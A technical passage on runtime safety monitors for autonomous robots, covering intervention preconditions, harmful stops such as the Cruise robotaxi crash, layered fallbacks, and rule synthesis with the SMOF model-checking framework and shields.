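In all these cases, the monitor chooses from interventions prepared in advance, whereas continuous safety filters calculate a correction from the robot's dynamics while it runs.

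### When an intervention can be relied on

In Masson's models, each intervention has an effect and preconditions. The effect is a list of changes the intervention makes impossible. For example, braking prevents the speed from rising into the next band. The designer may count on that effect only when the preconditions hold.

A static precondition concerns the robot's current state. For example, preventing the arm from extending helps only if the arm is still folded. If the arm is already extended, the monitor has to slow the platform instead.

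A sequential precondition concerns the state just before the intervention. In Masson's speed example, the brakes are certain to work only if the robot has just crossed from the safe band into the warning band. If it has been in the warning band for longer, its speed may already be just below v_max, and inertia can then carry it over the limit before the brakes take effect.

The full stop near a prohibited zone has the same kind of precondition, which is that the robot was far from the zone in the previous step. For collisions, the obstacle must also have been far away in the previous step, on the left, on the right or in front. A person who steps out from behind a parked vehicle two metres ahead breaks this precondition, because the monitor never had the 3.8 metres it needs. The monitor should still brake, since a slower collision does less harm, but the designer cannot claim that the rule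 prevents the collision.

The same gap can occur when the monitor starts up or recovers from a sensor failure. If the first reading is already in the warning band, there is no record of how long the robot has been there. A designer can close this gap by requiring the robot to be at a standstill with a safe reading before the main controller may move it.

These preconditions connect the arithmetic to the rules. The model contains no distances in metres or times in seconds, and is built on the assumption that a full stop works if the robot has just crossed the threshold. That assumption is true only if the designer made the margin wide enough. On a wet floor it may become false without any change in the model, and software that checks the rules would still report them as safe.

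### When stopping does harm

The calculations so far assume that a stationary robot is harmless. Masson cites research by Malm and colleagues, who found that most accidents between people and robots involve the robot crushing a person against an object. If the robot shuts down at that moment, the person stays trapped and the injury may get worse. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes contact in which a robot clamps part of the body from contact in which the person can recoil.

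For a robot arm that can clamp someone, releasing the pressure or backing away might be a better fallback. But backing away could trap somebody else or injure the same person further. To choose it safely, the monitor needs data on where the contact is and which direction is free.

A helicopter cannot stop in flight, so Arora and colleagues prepared trajectories for it to follow instead. Stopping can also be dangerous for robots with legs. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains that cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but a humanoid robot falls over without power. The fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

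Safety equipment introduced a new hazard for Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics. The company's *Built for the Real World* says Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell if communication with that controller failed.

Agility then added an onboard safety controller, a dedicated industrial computer separate from the main control system, and a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that in this kind of stop, the motors keep their power while the robot slows down and lose it only afterwards. This lets a wheeled robot stop more smoothly, but a robot that has to balance needs the power to get into a position where it no longer requires it.

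In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). When the robot detects a person, it can move out of the way, stop or sit. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has a much shorter distance to fall if it loses power.

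Kneeling takes time, however, and the safety margin should include that time. If it took two seconds (an assumed figure), a pedestrian walking at 5 kilometres per hour would come 2.8 metres closer while the robot knelt. The robot also has to choose the right response, which Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, said depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". A video can show that the robot can kneel, but not how reliably it detects people or chooses the right response. The international standard for robots that have to balance, ISO 25785-1, is still being written.

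### The Cruise robotaxi

An accident in San Francisco shows the danger of choosing the wrong fallback. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then pulled over with her still underneath.

Cruise (2024) released a report that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

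| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's software sends commands to steer and brake |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a second stop |
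| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to its final stop |

The first part of the timeline is a problem of margins. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely only by requesting the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane. Koopman correctly concludes that stopping in time was physically possible, but the taxi would have had no time to detect her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either.

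Koopman's stronger point is that slowing down 4.8 seconds before the impact would have created a margin that braking at the last moment could not provide. The software was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and their predicted paths at that point were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way.

After a collision, the taxi's software chose between two fallbacks, staying where it was or pulling over out of traffic, depending on the type of impact. Just before this impact, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the frontal collision as a side collision and chose the milder response, a stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but a map error made the software treat its position there as unacceptable.

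The car dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. According to Exponent, no hardware or software component had failed. Each worked as specified, but used a wrong estimate of where she was.

The industry calls the state that the taxi was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". As Koopman points out, the name overstates how safe this state is, because it refers only to a stable, stopped position that reduces the risk of a crash. A taxi with a broken sensor is better off at the side of the road than in a traffic lane, but if a person is under the taxi, moving there is the main danger.

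A person trapped against a wall may need the robot to move, but the woman in this accident needed the taxi to stay still. Rescuers asked Cruise's remote staff to keep it in place until they could free her, even though one of its tyres was resting on her leg. A rule to always stay put or always back away would therefore be wrong in some accidents. When the monitor cannot tell where the person is, staying still at least gives somebody time to locate them.

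A person could have quickly found out where the pedestrian was. Remote assistants connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. One of them reported seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps, and a side camera showed her legs throughout. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, the vehicle wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear. He suspects that the designers wanted to avoid blocking traffic, for which Cruise had already been heavily criticized.

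Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and updated the part that detects collisions and selects the response. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the taxi would have remained stationary with the updated version. Koopman's recommendation is more robust because it would keep the vehicle still even if the software misclassified the next collision in a new way.

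Cruise paid for the main investigation, and parts of the published report are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume that the report presents the company as favourably as possible. This possible bias matters less for the findings about the second movement, because they reflect badly on Cruise's design.

### A planned stop with an emergency stop behind it

A gentle, well-chosen stop is usually better than an abrupt one, but more things have to work for it to succeed. Designers can therefore combine the two. Kane and Koopman, for example, backed up the controller's soft stop with a reliable hard stop.

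The robot must still have enough room for a hard stop if the soft stop fails. Suppose the airport robot's soft stop brakes at 0.5 m/s², half the rate of the hard stop. The table above gives 6.7 metres for that braking rate, so the designer might start the soft stop when a person is 7.5 metres away. Meanwhile, the monitor calculates how much room a hard stop would need at the robot's current speed. This is 3.8 metres at full speed and 1.8 metres at half speed.

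If the soft stop works, the robot slows down and the hard stop isn't needed. If the main controller has crashed, the robot and the person approach each other at 2.8 metres per second. After about 1.3 seconds they are 3.8 metres apart, and the monitor brakes hard. The drawback of the extra layer is that the robot reacts to people at twice the distance, so it stops more often.

Bloem and colleagues proposed a different trigger, which Masson also describes. Their monitor corrects the controller's commands for a limited number of steps, changing them as little as possible, so a single error causes little disruption. If the controller makes another error within those steps, the monitor stops preserving the controller's intended behavior and enforces only the safety property.

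Cruise's taxis had a longer ladder of fallbacks, which depended on how much of the vehicle still worked:

| Degraded state | What still works | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything, but the vehicle needs service | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Driving, with a tolerated fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | Driving, with reduced performance | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
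| 4 | The secondary driving system | Slow down gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | No primary driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

The responses get simpler as the vehicle loses abilities. Pulling over requires working perception, a correct map and steering, while stopping in the lane requires little more than brakes. These responses were designed for malfunctions, so they did not help the taxi detect that it had run someone over.

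It did limit the harm, though. The woman's body resisted the movement, so one rear wheel turned differently from the others, which put the taxi into a degraded state that ended the manoeuvre. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Like the lasers, the wheel sensors did not identify a person, but they did not depend on the same mistaken interpretation of the scene. A backup is most useful when it relies on a different signal from the response it backs up.

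The taxi's second stop was slow, although Exponent describes it as immediate. Koopman notes that the degraded state called for gradual slowing, and the taxi took three seconds to come to rest. The fallback was designed for a faulty vehicle on an ordinary street and was too gentle for this situation.

An emergency stop is guaranteed only under certain conditions. Even brakes that are independent of all the robot's software depend on the grip of the tyres. If the designer calculated the stopping distance for a dry floor, the emergency stop fails on a wet one, together with the protective layers above it. The monitor therefore needs either a margin that allows for a wet floor from the start or a reliable way to detect a wet floor and slow the robot.

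A robot that has to balance may have no guaranteed stop, because a controlled stop requires working motors and a working balance controller, and the robot falls if either fails. Before Digit 5, Agility dealt with this by keeping its deployed humanoids behind physical barriers, which protect people even if every stop on the robot fails.

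## Generating the rules by model checking

Once the designer has set the margins and listed the interventions, someone has to decide which interventions the monitor applies in each warning state. The choice is obvious for a speed limit and a brake, but with several quantities and interventions there are many combinations, and a person can easily overlook a route to a catastrophic state. LAAS-CNRS developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) to find the right combinations automatically. The designer describes what the robot could physically do and how the monitor can intervene, and a program searches for strategies that are safe and permissive.

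The program relies on NuSMV, an existing model checker. A designer could instead write the rules by hand and use NuSMV only to check them, but LAAS-CNRS (2024) warns that this can be tedious and error-prone.

### What goes into the model

SMOF uses a separate model for each invariant, which keeps each model small enough for a person to check. The designer supplies five inputs:

| Input | What it describes | Example |
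|---|---|---|
| Partitioned variables | The bands into which each observation can fall | Speed is low, inside the margin, or at or above the limit |
| Continuity constraints | Which bands can follow each other | Speed stays in its band or moves to a neighbouring one |
| Dependency constraints | How one observation limits another | The distance to a prohibited zone cannot change while the robot stands still |
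| Catastrophic states | The combinations that violate the invariant | Speed is at or above the limit |
| Interventions | What each one prevents, and under which preconditions | Braking prevents the speed from rising to the next band |

NuSMV builds the states by combining the bands of all the variables. For example, a variable with three bands and another with two give six states. By default, any state can follow any other, and the designer adds constraints to remove physically impossible transitions. SMOF's template also removes every transition out of a catastrophic state, because the method treats such states as irreversible.

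The model leaves out the main controller. Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014), in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, make no restrictive assumption about the controller's behaviour, so it may do anything physically possible. A strategy that is safe in this model therefore protects against any fault in the controller, including faults nobody has thought of. The model also has no clock, so a step can represent a very short time or a long one, and only the order of the states matters.

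From these inputs, the tool picks out the warning states, which are the states with a direct transition to a catastrophic one. A strategy assigns a set of interventions to each warning state. Masson writes it as a function:

R : S_w → P(I)

Here S_w is the set of warning states, I is the set of interventions, and P(I) contains every subset of I. With two interventions, P(I) has four members: the monitor can do nothing, apply either intervention alone, or apply both. Each intervention removes transitions from the model. A good strategy removes every transition to a catastrophic state and as few others as possible.

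### The two requirements as formulas

SMOF expresses its requirements in computation tree logic (CTL), a notation for statements about the possible futures of a system. Its operators combine two letters. A means "on every path into the future" and E means "on at least one path". G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". The safety requirement is:

AG(¬cata)

In words, the robot is never in a catastrophic state, whichever path it takes. The default permissiveness requirement applies to each non-catastrophic state s:

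AG(EF(s))

In words, at least one path leads to s from every state the robot can reach. The robot does not have to take that path, but the monitor must not block every path to s. If a monitor kept the brakes on permanently, the robot would satisfy the safety formula but fail the permissiveness formula for every state in which it moves.

Masson calls this default universal permissiveness. A designer can settle for simple permissiveness, EF(s), which requires only a path from the initial state to s. An emergency stop that the robot cannot release by itself can satisfy simple permissiveness but not universal permissiveness, because the robot can move before the stop but not after it.

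Machin and colleagues also define a stricter property, which they call continuous reachability:

AG(EF(s ∧ EG(s)))

This means the robot can always get to s and then stay there. A state where the monitor forces the robot to slow down fails this test, because the robot can only pass through it. Ensuring safety usually reduces continuous reachability, so Machin and colleagues do not require continuous reachability by default. They use it to compare the strategies the search finds.

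### A speed limit with one brake

For a limit on the airport robot's speed, the designer has to write only three lines:

```
VAR v : Continuity(0, 2, 0);
DEFINE cata := v=2;
VAR brake : Interv(TRUE, v=0, next(v)!=v+1);
```

The speed variable v has three bands, 0 (safe), 1 (warning) and 2 (catastrophic, as defined by "cata"). It starts in band 0, and "Continuity" allows it to change by at most one band per step.

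The last line describes the brake. "TRUE" means the brake has no static precondition. The sequential precondition, v=0, means the speed must have been in band 0 just before the brake came on. The effect is that the next speed band is not one higher than the current one.

| From | Possible next bands without a monitor | Possible next bands with the brake on in band 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Band 0 (safe) | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
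| Band 1 (warning) | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Band 2 (catastrophic) | none | never reached |

Band 1 is the only warning state and the brake is the only intervention, so there are two strategies. If the monitor does nothing in band 1, the robot can reach band 2 and AG(¬cata) fails. If the monitor brakes, the transition to band 2 disappears. The robot can still move back and forth between bands 0 and 1, so AG(EF(s)) holds for both bands. The brake's precondition also holds, because the robot can enter band 1 only from band 0. SMOF returns braking in band 1 as the only solution.

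### The arm that must stay folded at speed

The KUKA robot's arm must not extend beyond the platform while the platform drives fast. According to Machin and colleagues, the platform's collision avoidance measures only the distance from the base to obstacles, so an extended arm could hit a person even when the base would miss them.

The speed has three bands and the arm two positions, which gives six states:

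| Speed | Arm | Type of state | How the next step could be catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Folded | Safe | It could not, because speed cannot skip a band |
| Low | Extended | Safe | It could not, for the same reason |
| In the margin | Folded | Warning | The speed rises and the arm extends at the same time |
| In the margin | Extended | Warning | The speed rises |
| High | Folded | Warning | The arm extends |
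| High | Extended | Catastrophic | |

The third row is easy to miss because two things have to change in a single step. Machin and colleagues consider such coincidences possible but highly unlikely. They include coincidences when checking safety but ignore them when checking permissiveness, so that a state does not count as reachable if only a coincidence can lead to it.

Suppose the monitor can only brake, and braking has the same effect and sequential precondition as in the speed example. When the speed is high and the arm is folded, the robot is one arm movement away from the catastrophic state. The brake cannot prevent that movement, so the monitor has to prevent high speed by braking whenever the speed enters the margin, even when the arm is folded.

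This strategy is safe, but it prevents the robot from driving fast with its arm folded, which is not dangerous in itself. AG(EF(s)) fails for that state, and so does EF(s), because the robot cannot reach the state even from its initial state. SMOF therefore returns no strategy under either version of permissiveness.

**Braking and an arm lock.** The team then added an interlock that prevents the arm from extending. Its static precondition is that the arm is still folded. Each of the three warning states now has four options, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 strategies. Going through the warning states one at a time leaves a single solution:

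- When the speed is in the margin and the arm is extended, the lock is useless because the arm is already out. The monitor has to brake.
- When the speed is in the margin and the arm is folded, the monitor has to do something, because the speed could rise as the arm extends. If it braked here too, the robot could never reach high speed. It therefore has to lock the arm and leave the brakes off.
- When the speed is high and the arm is folded, the monitor has to lock the arm. Braking would not stop the arm from extending, and the model does not guarantee its effect here anyway, because the speed was not low one step earlier.

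| Warning state | With the brake only | With the brake and the arm lock |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in the margin, arm folded | Brake | Lock the arm |
| Speed in the margin, arm extended | Brake | Brake |
| Speed high, arm folded | Never reached | Lock the arm |

The robot can now reach each of the five non-catastrophic states from any other. For example, to go from driving fast to working with the arm, it slows down until its speed is below the margin. The lock then releases, and the arm extends. The robot has to fold the arm before it can drive fast again.

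The rules also depend on each other. Without the lock, the arm could extend when the speed was already close to the limit, and the brake would then come on too late. The lock ensures that the robot can enter the state "in the margin, arm extended" only from low speed, so the brake's precondition always holds.

Machin and colleagues also derived this strategy interactively, which shows what the model checker contributes. When a property fails, NuSMV returns a counterexample, in this case a path to the catastrophic state. The designer chooses a warning state on the path, normally the last one before the catastrophe. NuSMV then tests each intervention i in that state:

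i → (precondition ∧ AX(¬cata))

AX means "in every possible next state", so an intervention passes if its precondition holds and no next state is catastrophic. The designer picks one that passes, and NuSMV then searches for another path to a catastrophic state. For the arm, three rounds blocked every path.

Their automatic search returned three strategies for the same rule, while Masson's returned one, because the brake was modelled differently. In the 2014 version, braking lowers the speed by one band at every step and has no sequential precondition, so when the speed is high and the arm is folded, the monitor can lock the arm, brake, or do both. Machin and colleagues chose the strategy that only locks the arm because it lets the robot keep driving fast.

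The options that brake at high speed without the lock also rely on a stronger assumption, that the brakes bring the speed below the limit before the arm gets beyond the platform. This assumption is built into the model, since both happen in one step. A strategy from SMOF therefore depends on how someone models the brake, even when the robot, the hazard and the list of interventions stay the same.

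### Searching the tree of strategies

A computer can easily test 64 strategies one by one, but in general k interventions and w warning states give (2^k)^w strategies. A simplified model of the airport robot's collision rule, with two interventions and 16 warning states, has more than four billion strategies. The search failed on a fuller model of that rule with 94 warning states.

SMOF uses a branch-and-bound search, which builds strategies step by step and abandons unpromising ones early. Masson and colleagues draw the search as a tree in which each level corresponds to a warning state, and each branch at that level to a combination of interventions for that state. A path from the root to the bottom is a complete strategy. As it searches, the program adds the rules chosen so far to the model and calls NuSMV to check whether to continue, cut the branch or record a solution. By default, it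 runs up to 15 of these computations in parallel, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Download* page.

The program can safely cut a branch of the search because, as Machin and colleagues note, interventions only remove transitions. If the rules chosen so far have closed the last path between two non-catastrophic states, no further rule can reopen it. The program can then discard all strategies that add to those rules without checking them.

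In the arm example, suppose the search starts with the state "in the margin, arm extended". It rejects three of the four options because they are unsafe or contain a useless lock, which leaves only braking. It then tries four options for "in the margin, arm folded" and four for "high, arm folded", keeping only the lock in each case. With ideal pruning, the search would examine 12 partial strategies instead of 64 complete ones.

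The search can also return too many strategies. Another rule for the KUKA robot limits its speed while it carries a box on its platform. For one version of this rule, Machin and colleagues' program returned 32 strategies. All of them brake in every warning state. One does nothing else, and the other 31 also restrict the gripper unnecessarily.

To avoid such lists, later versions can look for minimal strategies. A strategy is minimal if removing any one of its interventions would violate the invariant. Masson describes three variants of the search:

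| Variant | What it returns | What an empty result means |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Every safe and permissive strategy, with an optional filter for the minimal ones | No solution exists |
| Broad | Every minimal strategy and some that are not minimal | No solution exists |
| Fast | Some of the minimal strategies | A solution may still exist |

If the broad variant finds no solution, the model has none, even though this variant skips some strategies. Removing unnecessary interventions one by one would reduce any solution to a minimal one, which the search would have found. For both the exhaustive and the broad variant, "no solution" applies only to the model as the designer wrote it. For example, braking alone gave no solution for the arm, but adding a lock gave one.

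The fast variant prunes more aggressively and works well in most cases, but Masson reports that it can cut every solution when interventions have sequential preconditions. The arm example suggests why. The rule "brake when the speed is in the margin and the arm is extended" appears unreliable until the search has added the arm lock in another state, so a search that rejected the rule before then would discard the only solution. If the fast variant finds no solution, the designer should therefore try another variant before changing the robot or relaxing the requirements.

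### Combining the strategies

The search handles one invariant at a time, so two strategies that are each correct can still conflict. In Masson's example, a car has one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind is too close. In dense traffic, both conditions can hold at once.

SMOF therefore merges the models and checks them together. The models may divide the same quantity into different ranges. For example, the airport robot's speed rule has three bands, while its collision rule distinguishes only between stopped and moving. The merged model has four speed bands: stopped, moving at low speed, in the margin, and at or above the limit.

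If one strategy applies an intervention, the merged model applies its effect in every other model that includes it. NuSMV then detects direct contradictions, such as a speed that has to rise and fall in the same step. It cannot detect conflicts that have no effect on the variables in the models, so the designer has to list the pairs of interventions that must never coincide. For each pair i and j, NuSMV checks:

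AG(¬(i ∧ j))

This means the monitor never applies both at the same time. The check tests permissiveness again, because one rule may require a stop that blocks a state another rule had left open. The airport robot's four strategies passed the check.

### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis is another way to generate rules, besides tree search. Könighofer (2024), in *Reactive Synthesis*, contrasts it with verification, for which engineers have to write both the system and its specification. For synthesis, they write only the specification, and a program computes the system by solving a game between the system and its environment.

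The game is between the safety monitor and an opponent that controls everything else, including the main controller, the people nearby and the slope of the floor. The monitor wins if the robot never enters a catastrophic state, whatever the opponent does.

A program can solve such a game by working backwards. It first marks the catastrophic states as lost. It then marks every state from which the opponent can move to a lost state whichever interventions the monitor chooses, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In the arm example with only a brake, "high, arm extended" is lost from the start. "High, arm folded" is marked next, because the brake cannot stop the arm from extending. When the speed is in the margin, braking keeps the robot out of both states, so the program finds no more lost states and stops. The winning strategy is to brake whenever the speed enters the margin, which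 is the safe but overly restrictive strategy described earlier.

Permissiveness is less natural to express as a game. Solving a game normally means finding what one player can force whatever the other does, but AG(EF(s)) requires only that a path to s always remains open. The main controller, which is on the opponent's side, would have to take that path.

The LAAS-CNRS team reformulated the problem so that a game solver could handle it. *Model-Checking and Game theory for Synthesis of Safety Rules* compares two programs, one based on NuSMV and the other on TIGA, an extension of the model checker UPPAAL. The team says it decided against the game version for performance reasons. That decision concerned only these two programs, so it does not show that game solving is slower in general.

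Supervisor synthesis, a related technique from control theory, directly computes the monitor that leaves the robot the most freedom. Machin and colleagues drew on it but objected that it doesn't let the designer specify which states matter more. SMOF returns a list of strategies instead, so the designer can choose between one that slows the robot down and one that restricts its arm.

### Shields

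In 2015, Bloem and colleagues also used a game to build their monitor, which corrects the controller's commands as little as possible. They called the monitor a shield and the method shield synthesis. According to Masson, the game is used to find a strategy that balances preventing violations against preserving the controller's original commands.

A strategy can be permissive without keeping interference to a minimum. SMOF's arm lock is on whenever the robot drives fast, even if the controller never tries to extend the arm. The strategy still counts as permissive because every non-catastrophic state remains reachable. A shield would do nothing until the controller sent a command to extend the arm, and would then replace that command.

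A shield therefore interferes less with a working controller, but it has to intercept every command and correct it in time, and an independent monitor may not be able to do this. If the arm starts moving without a command, for example because of a fault in the motor electronics, a lock that is already on still works, but a shield that only checks commands would not detect the movement.

Other forms of runtime enforcement can also delay a command. Bloem and colleagues doubted that delaying commands suits systems that have to react continuously, but research on it has continued. For example, Sarwar and colleagues presented a cruise control enforcer in 2026 that delays acceleration commands.

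The delay is harmless here because accelerating a second late only makes the car slower, but delaying a command to brake could cause the crash the enforcer is meant to prevent. The 2026 work also handles a distance that changes continuously between commands, whereas SMOF and the 2015 shield divide behaviour into discrete steps.

### What the guarantee rests on

When SMOF returns a strategy, NuSMV has proved that the model satisfies both formulas. Whether the robot itself is safe depends on how well the model represents it.

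A false constraint in the model is worse for safety than a missing one. If the designer forgets a constraint, the model includes transitions the real robot cannot make. Machin and colleagues point out that a strategy that is safe in this larger model is also safe on the robot. The permissiveness result becomes unreliable, though, because a state may be reachable only by a path that does not exist in reality. A false constraint removes behavior that can really happen, so the search ignores it.

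The rule about carrying boxes relies on such a constraint. At first the monitor could only brake, and the search found no solution because the monitor cannot control when a box arrives on the platform. Braking would have had to keep the robot below the lower speed limit for carrying boxes at all times, even with an empty platform. The team then added the gripper to the model and assumed that only the robot's own arm puts boxes on the platform, and the search found the 32 strategies. But if a worker ignores the regulations and puts a box on the platform while the robot is driving fast, the robot violates the invariant in one step, and none of the 32 strategies can prevent it.

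The model also assumes that every intervention works when its preconditions hold. For a brake, Machin and colleagues note that this requires assumptions about the steepest slope and the strongest motor torque. An interlock also has to take effect immediately. As with the wet floor, NuSMV cannot detect when such an assumption stops being true.

Machin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has no faults and that its sensors are perfect. They rely on redundancy and conventional verification to achieve this in practice. They credit Woodman and colleagues, who also derived their monitor's rules from a hazard analysis, with taking sensor uncertainty into account. That monitor intervenes when its observations become too uncertain, but its designers worked out the rules by intuition.

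Copying a correct strategy can introduce errors. In their 2016 presentation, Masson and colleagues appear to have swapped the two interventions for the arm, so that the monitor brakes when the arm is folded and locks the arm when it is already extended. A monitor built from that slide would leave the brakes off in the one state where the robot needs them. The code that runs on the robot therefore needs its own check against the strategy that NuSMV verified.

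A monitor can also check some of the model's assumptions while the robot is running. Masson describes work by Desai and colleagues, who model-checked a robot's software under assumptions about its low-level controller and its surroundings, and added a monitor to detect when those assumptions no longer held. A monitor on the KUKA robot could similarly check an assumption about its boxes. If the platform's sensor detects a new box that the gripper was not holding, somebody else must have put it there. The monitor would detect this too late to prevent the violation, but it could still slow the robot before the box slid off.

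## Checking that the rules leave the robot able to work

Safe rules are usually easy to find, because switching the robot off is safe in most cases. It is harder to find rules that also let the robot do its job. Without a monitor, the robot in a SMOF model can reach every physically possible state, including the catastrophic ones. Interventions block dangerous movements, but they usually block some safe ones too. For example, braking to protect people from an extended arm also prevents the robot from driving fast with its arm folded.

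Whether such a loss matters depends on the robot's tasks, but the default version of SMOF has no information about them. It checks reachability instead, on the assumption that a robot that can still reach all its states can still do its work.

### Universal, simple and custom permissiveness

Masson added a third kind of permissiveness to the two that SMOF already offered:

| Kind | Formula | What it requires |
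|---|---|---|
| Universal | AG(EF(s)) for every non-catastrophic state s | The robot can always get back to every state |
| Simple | EF(s) for every non-catastrophic state s | The robot can reach every state from its initial state, but may lose some after an intervention |
| Custom | AG(EF(req)) for every task | The robot can always get back to at least one state in which it can do the task |

Universal permissiveness is often too strict. Under a speed limit, it requires the robot to be able to enter the margin just below the limit, although the robot normally cruises well below that. Simple permissiveness gives the designer too little information because it treats all states alike. A strategy that makes one unimportant state unreachable after an intervention gets the same result as one that leaves the robot unable to move.

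For custom permissiveness, the designer writes a small second model of the robot's tasks. The KUKA robot, for example, has to drive at cruising speed, move slowly, extend its arm and fold it again. The designer expresses each task as a condition, such as "speed at or above the minimum cruising speed", and the tool turns it into a formula. The task model can divide speed into different bands from those in the safety model, so the designer also has to specify how the two sets of bands relate to each other.

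With these four tasks, SMOF accepts a brake-only strategy for the arm, which it had rejected under universal permissiveness. The robot can no longer drive above the speed limit with its arm folded, but none of its tasks requires that. In return, the monitor never restricts the arm. But if the designer forgets to list a task, SMOF may return rules that make that task impossible, without warning.

### The prohibited zone

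The airport robot's rule about prohibited zones shows how the three kinds differ. The model has three bands for the distance to the zone (far, close and inside) and two for speed (stopped and moving). It includes speed because distance alone cannot distinguish a stopped robot from one driving parallel to the edge of the zone. The monitor's only intervention is a full stop, which it applies when the robot gets close.

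After the stop, the robot is stationary and close to the zone. Its distance cannot change, so the monitor never releases the stop, and the robot can no longer reach the other three non-catastrophic states ("far and stopped", "far and moving" and "close and moving"). SMOF therefore finds no strategy under universal permissiveness. Under simple permissiveness, it returns the full stop as a strategy, because the robot could reach all four states before the monitor intervened.

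Custom permissiveness leads to the same strategy but makes its drawback explicit. Masson defined two tasks, "move" and "stop". The search failed again because of "move", so Masson relaxed the requirement for that task alone. The robot must be able to move until the monitor intervenes, but it no longer has to be able to move afterwards. After an intervention, a person has to take the robot to an authorised area and restart it.

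Masson argues that this is reasonable because a controller that brings the robot so close to a prohibited zone is probably faulty. This argument does not cover errors in the robot's position data, which the monitor uses to calculate the distance. Such an error could strand a robot whose controller is working correctly.

### The collision rule for the airport robot

The airport robot must not hit anything, but it has to drive right beside a lamp to measure it. Masson's team first published this case in 2017, in *Synthesis of safety rules for active monitoring*.

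The team began with a simplified model with one obstacle, represented as a point. They assumed that the robot is not responsible if something hits it from behind, as in a car accident, so the monitor covers only the front and sides. The robot has four-wheel steering and can turn on the spot, so it could hit something close behind it. Two more invariants therefore forbid reversing and sharp turns.

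The robot's measuring sensor sticks out on its right side. To tell lamps from people, the designers added a third laser on the sensor's support, higher than the other two. If a lower laser detects something and the upper one does not, the obstacle is low enough to pass under the sensor.

Before the team added a second intervention, the monitor could only stop the robot, and SMOF found no strategy that was both safe and permissive. When the team dropped the permissiveness requirement, SMOF returned a strategy that stops the robot whenever any obstacle is near, so the robot would never get past the first lamp.

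In most applications a robot should leave a warning state as soon as possible, but this one has to work in warning states, with a lamp close enough for the platform to hit in one step. The monitor had to block that step while letting the robot drive on. The solution was to restrict turns to the right, which prevents the robot from getting any closer to the lamps. This works only for obstacles that stand still, so the model allows it only for low ones. It took several rounds of discussion to find an effective intervention that Sterela's engineers could implement with high integrity.

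SMOF then returned a single strategy for the model's 16 warning states. In 14 of them, a high obstacle is near and the monitor stops the robot. In the other two, the robot is driving beside a low obstacle and the monitor restricts right turns. The monitor therefore intervenes the whole time the robot measures lamps.

**The realistic model.** A single point cannot represent a wall, or a lamp and a person at the same time. The team replaced it with five zones that can be occupied independently:

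| Zone | What the monitor can distinguish | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Front and left | Empty or occupied | Stops if it is occupied |
| Front right | Empty, low obstacles only, or a high obstacle | Restricts right turns for a low obstacle, stops for a high one |
| Under the sensor's support | Empty, low obstacles only, or a high obstacle | Restricts right turns for a low obstacle, stops for a high one |
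| Further out on the right | Whether there is a high obstacle | Stops if there is one |
| The platform itself | Whether something is touching it | Stops if something is |

In the first model, an obstacle could get close only by passing through neighbouring positions. The zones do not include this information, so the team had to add it as constraints. For example, nothing can touch the platform if the zones around it were empty one step earlier, and lamps cannot appear or disappear while the robot stands still. Masson describes this modelling as arduous.

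The new model has 94 warning states. With two interventions, that gives 4⁹⁴ possible strategies, a number with 57 digits. The broad search did not finish in a realistic time. The fast search ended after 4 minutes and found nothing. This result was inconclusive because the full stop has a sequential precondition.

The team therefore wrote the strategy in the table by hand, based on the solution to the simplified model. NuSMV could check this one strategy in the model that was too large to search, and it confirmed that the strategy is safe and universally permissive.

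The monitor sometimes has to apply a full stop and restrict right turns at the same time. If a person is in front of the robot and a lamp is at its front right, the full stop protects the person, but the lamp may already be closer than the braking distance. Restricting right turns keeps the robot from hitting the lamp while it brakes.

This strategy is universally permissive, while the full stop near a prohibited zone is not, because the model allows a high obstacle to move away from a stationary robot but a zone never moves. This is realistic if the obstacle is a person, but a robot that stops at a wall stays there until someone fetches it. The same is true of a lamp on the left, where the monitor cannot tell low obstacles from high ones. The formula requires only that a way out exists in the model, regardless of who has to act or how long that takes.

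### What to do when the search finds no strategy

When a search fails, SMOF does not explain why. For a model with six states, the designer can draw the graph and look for the problem, but this is impractical for larger models. Masson proposes a procedure:

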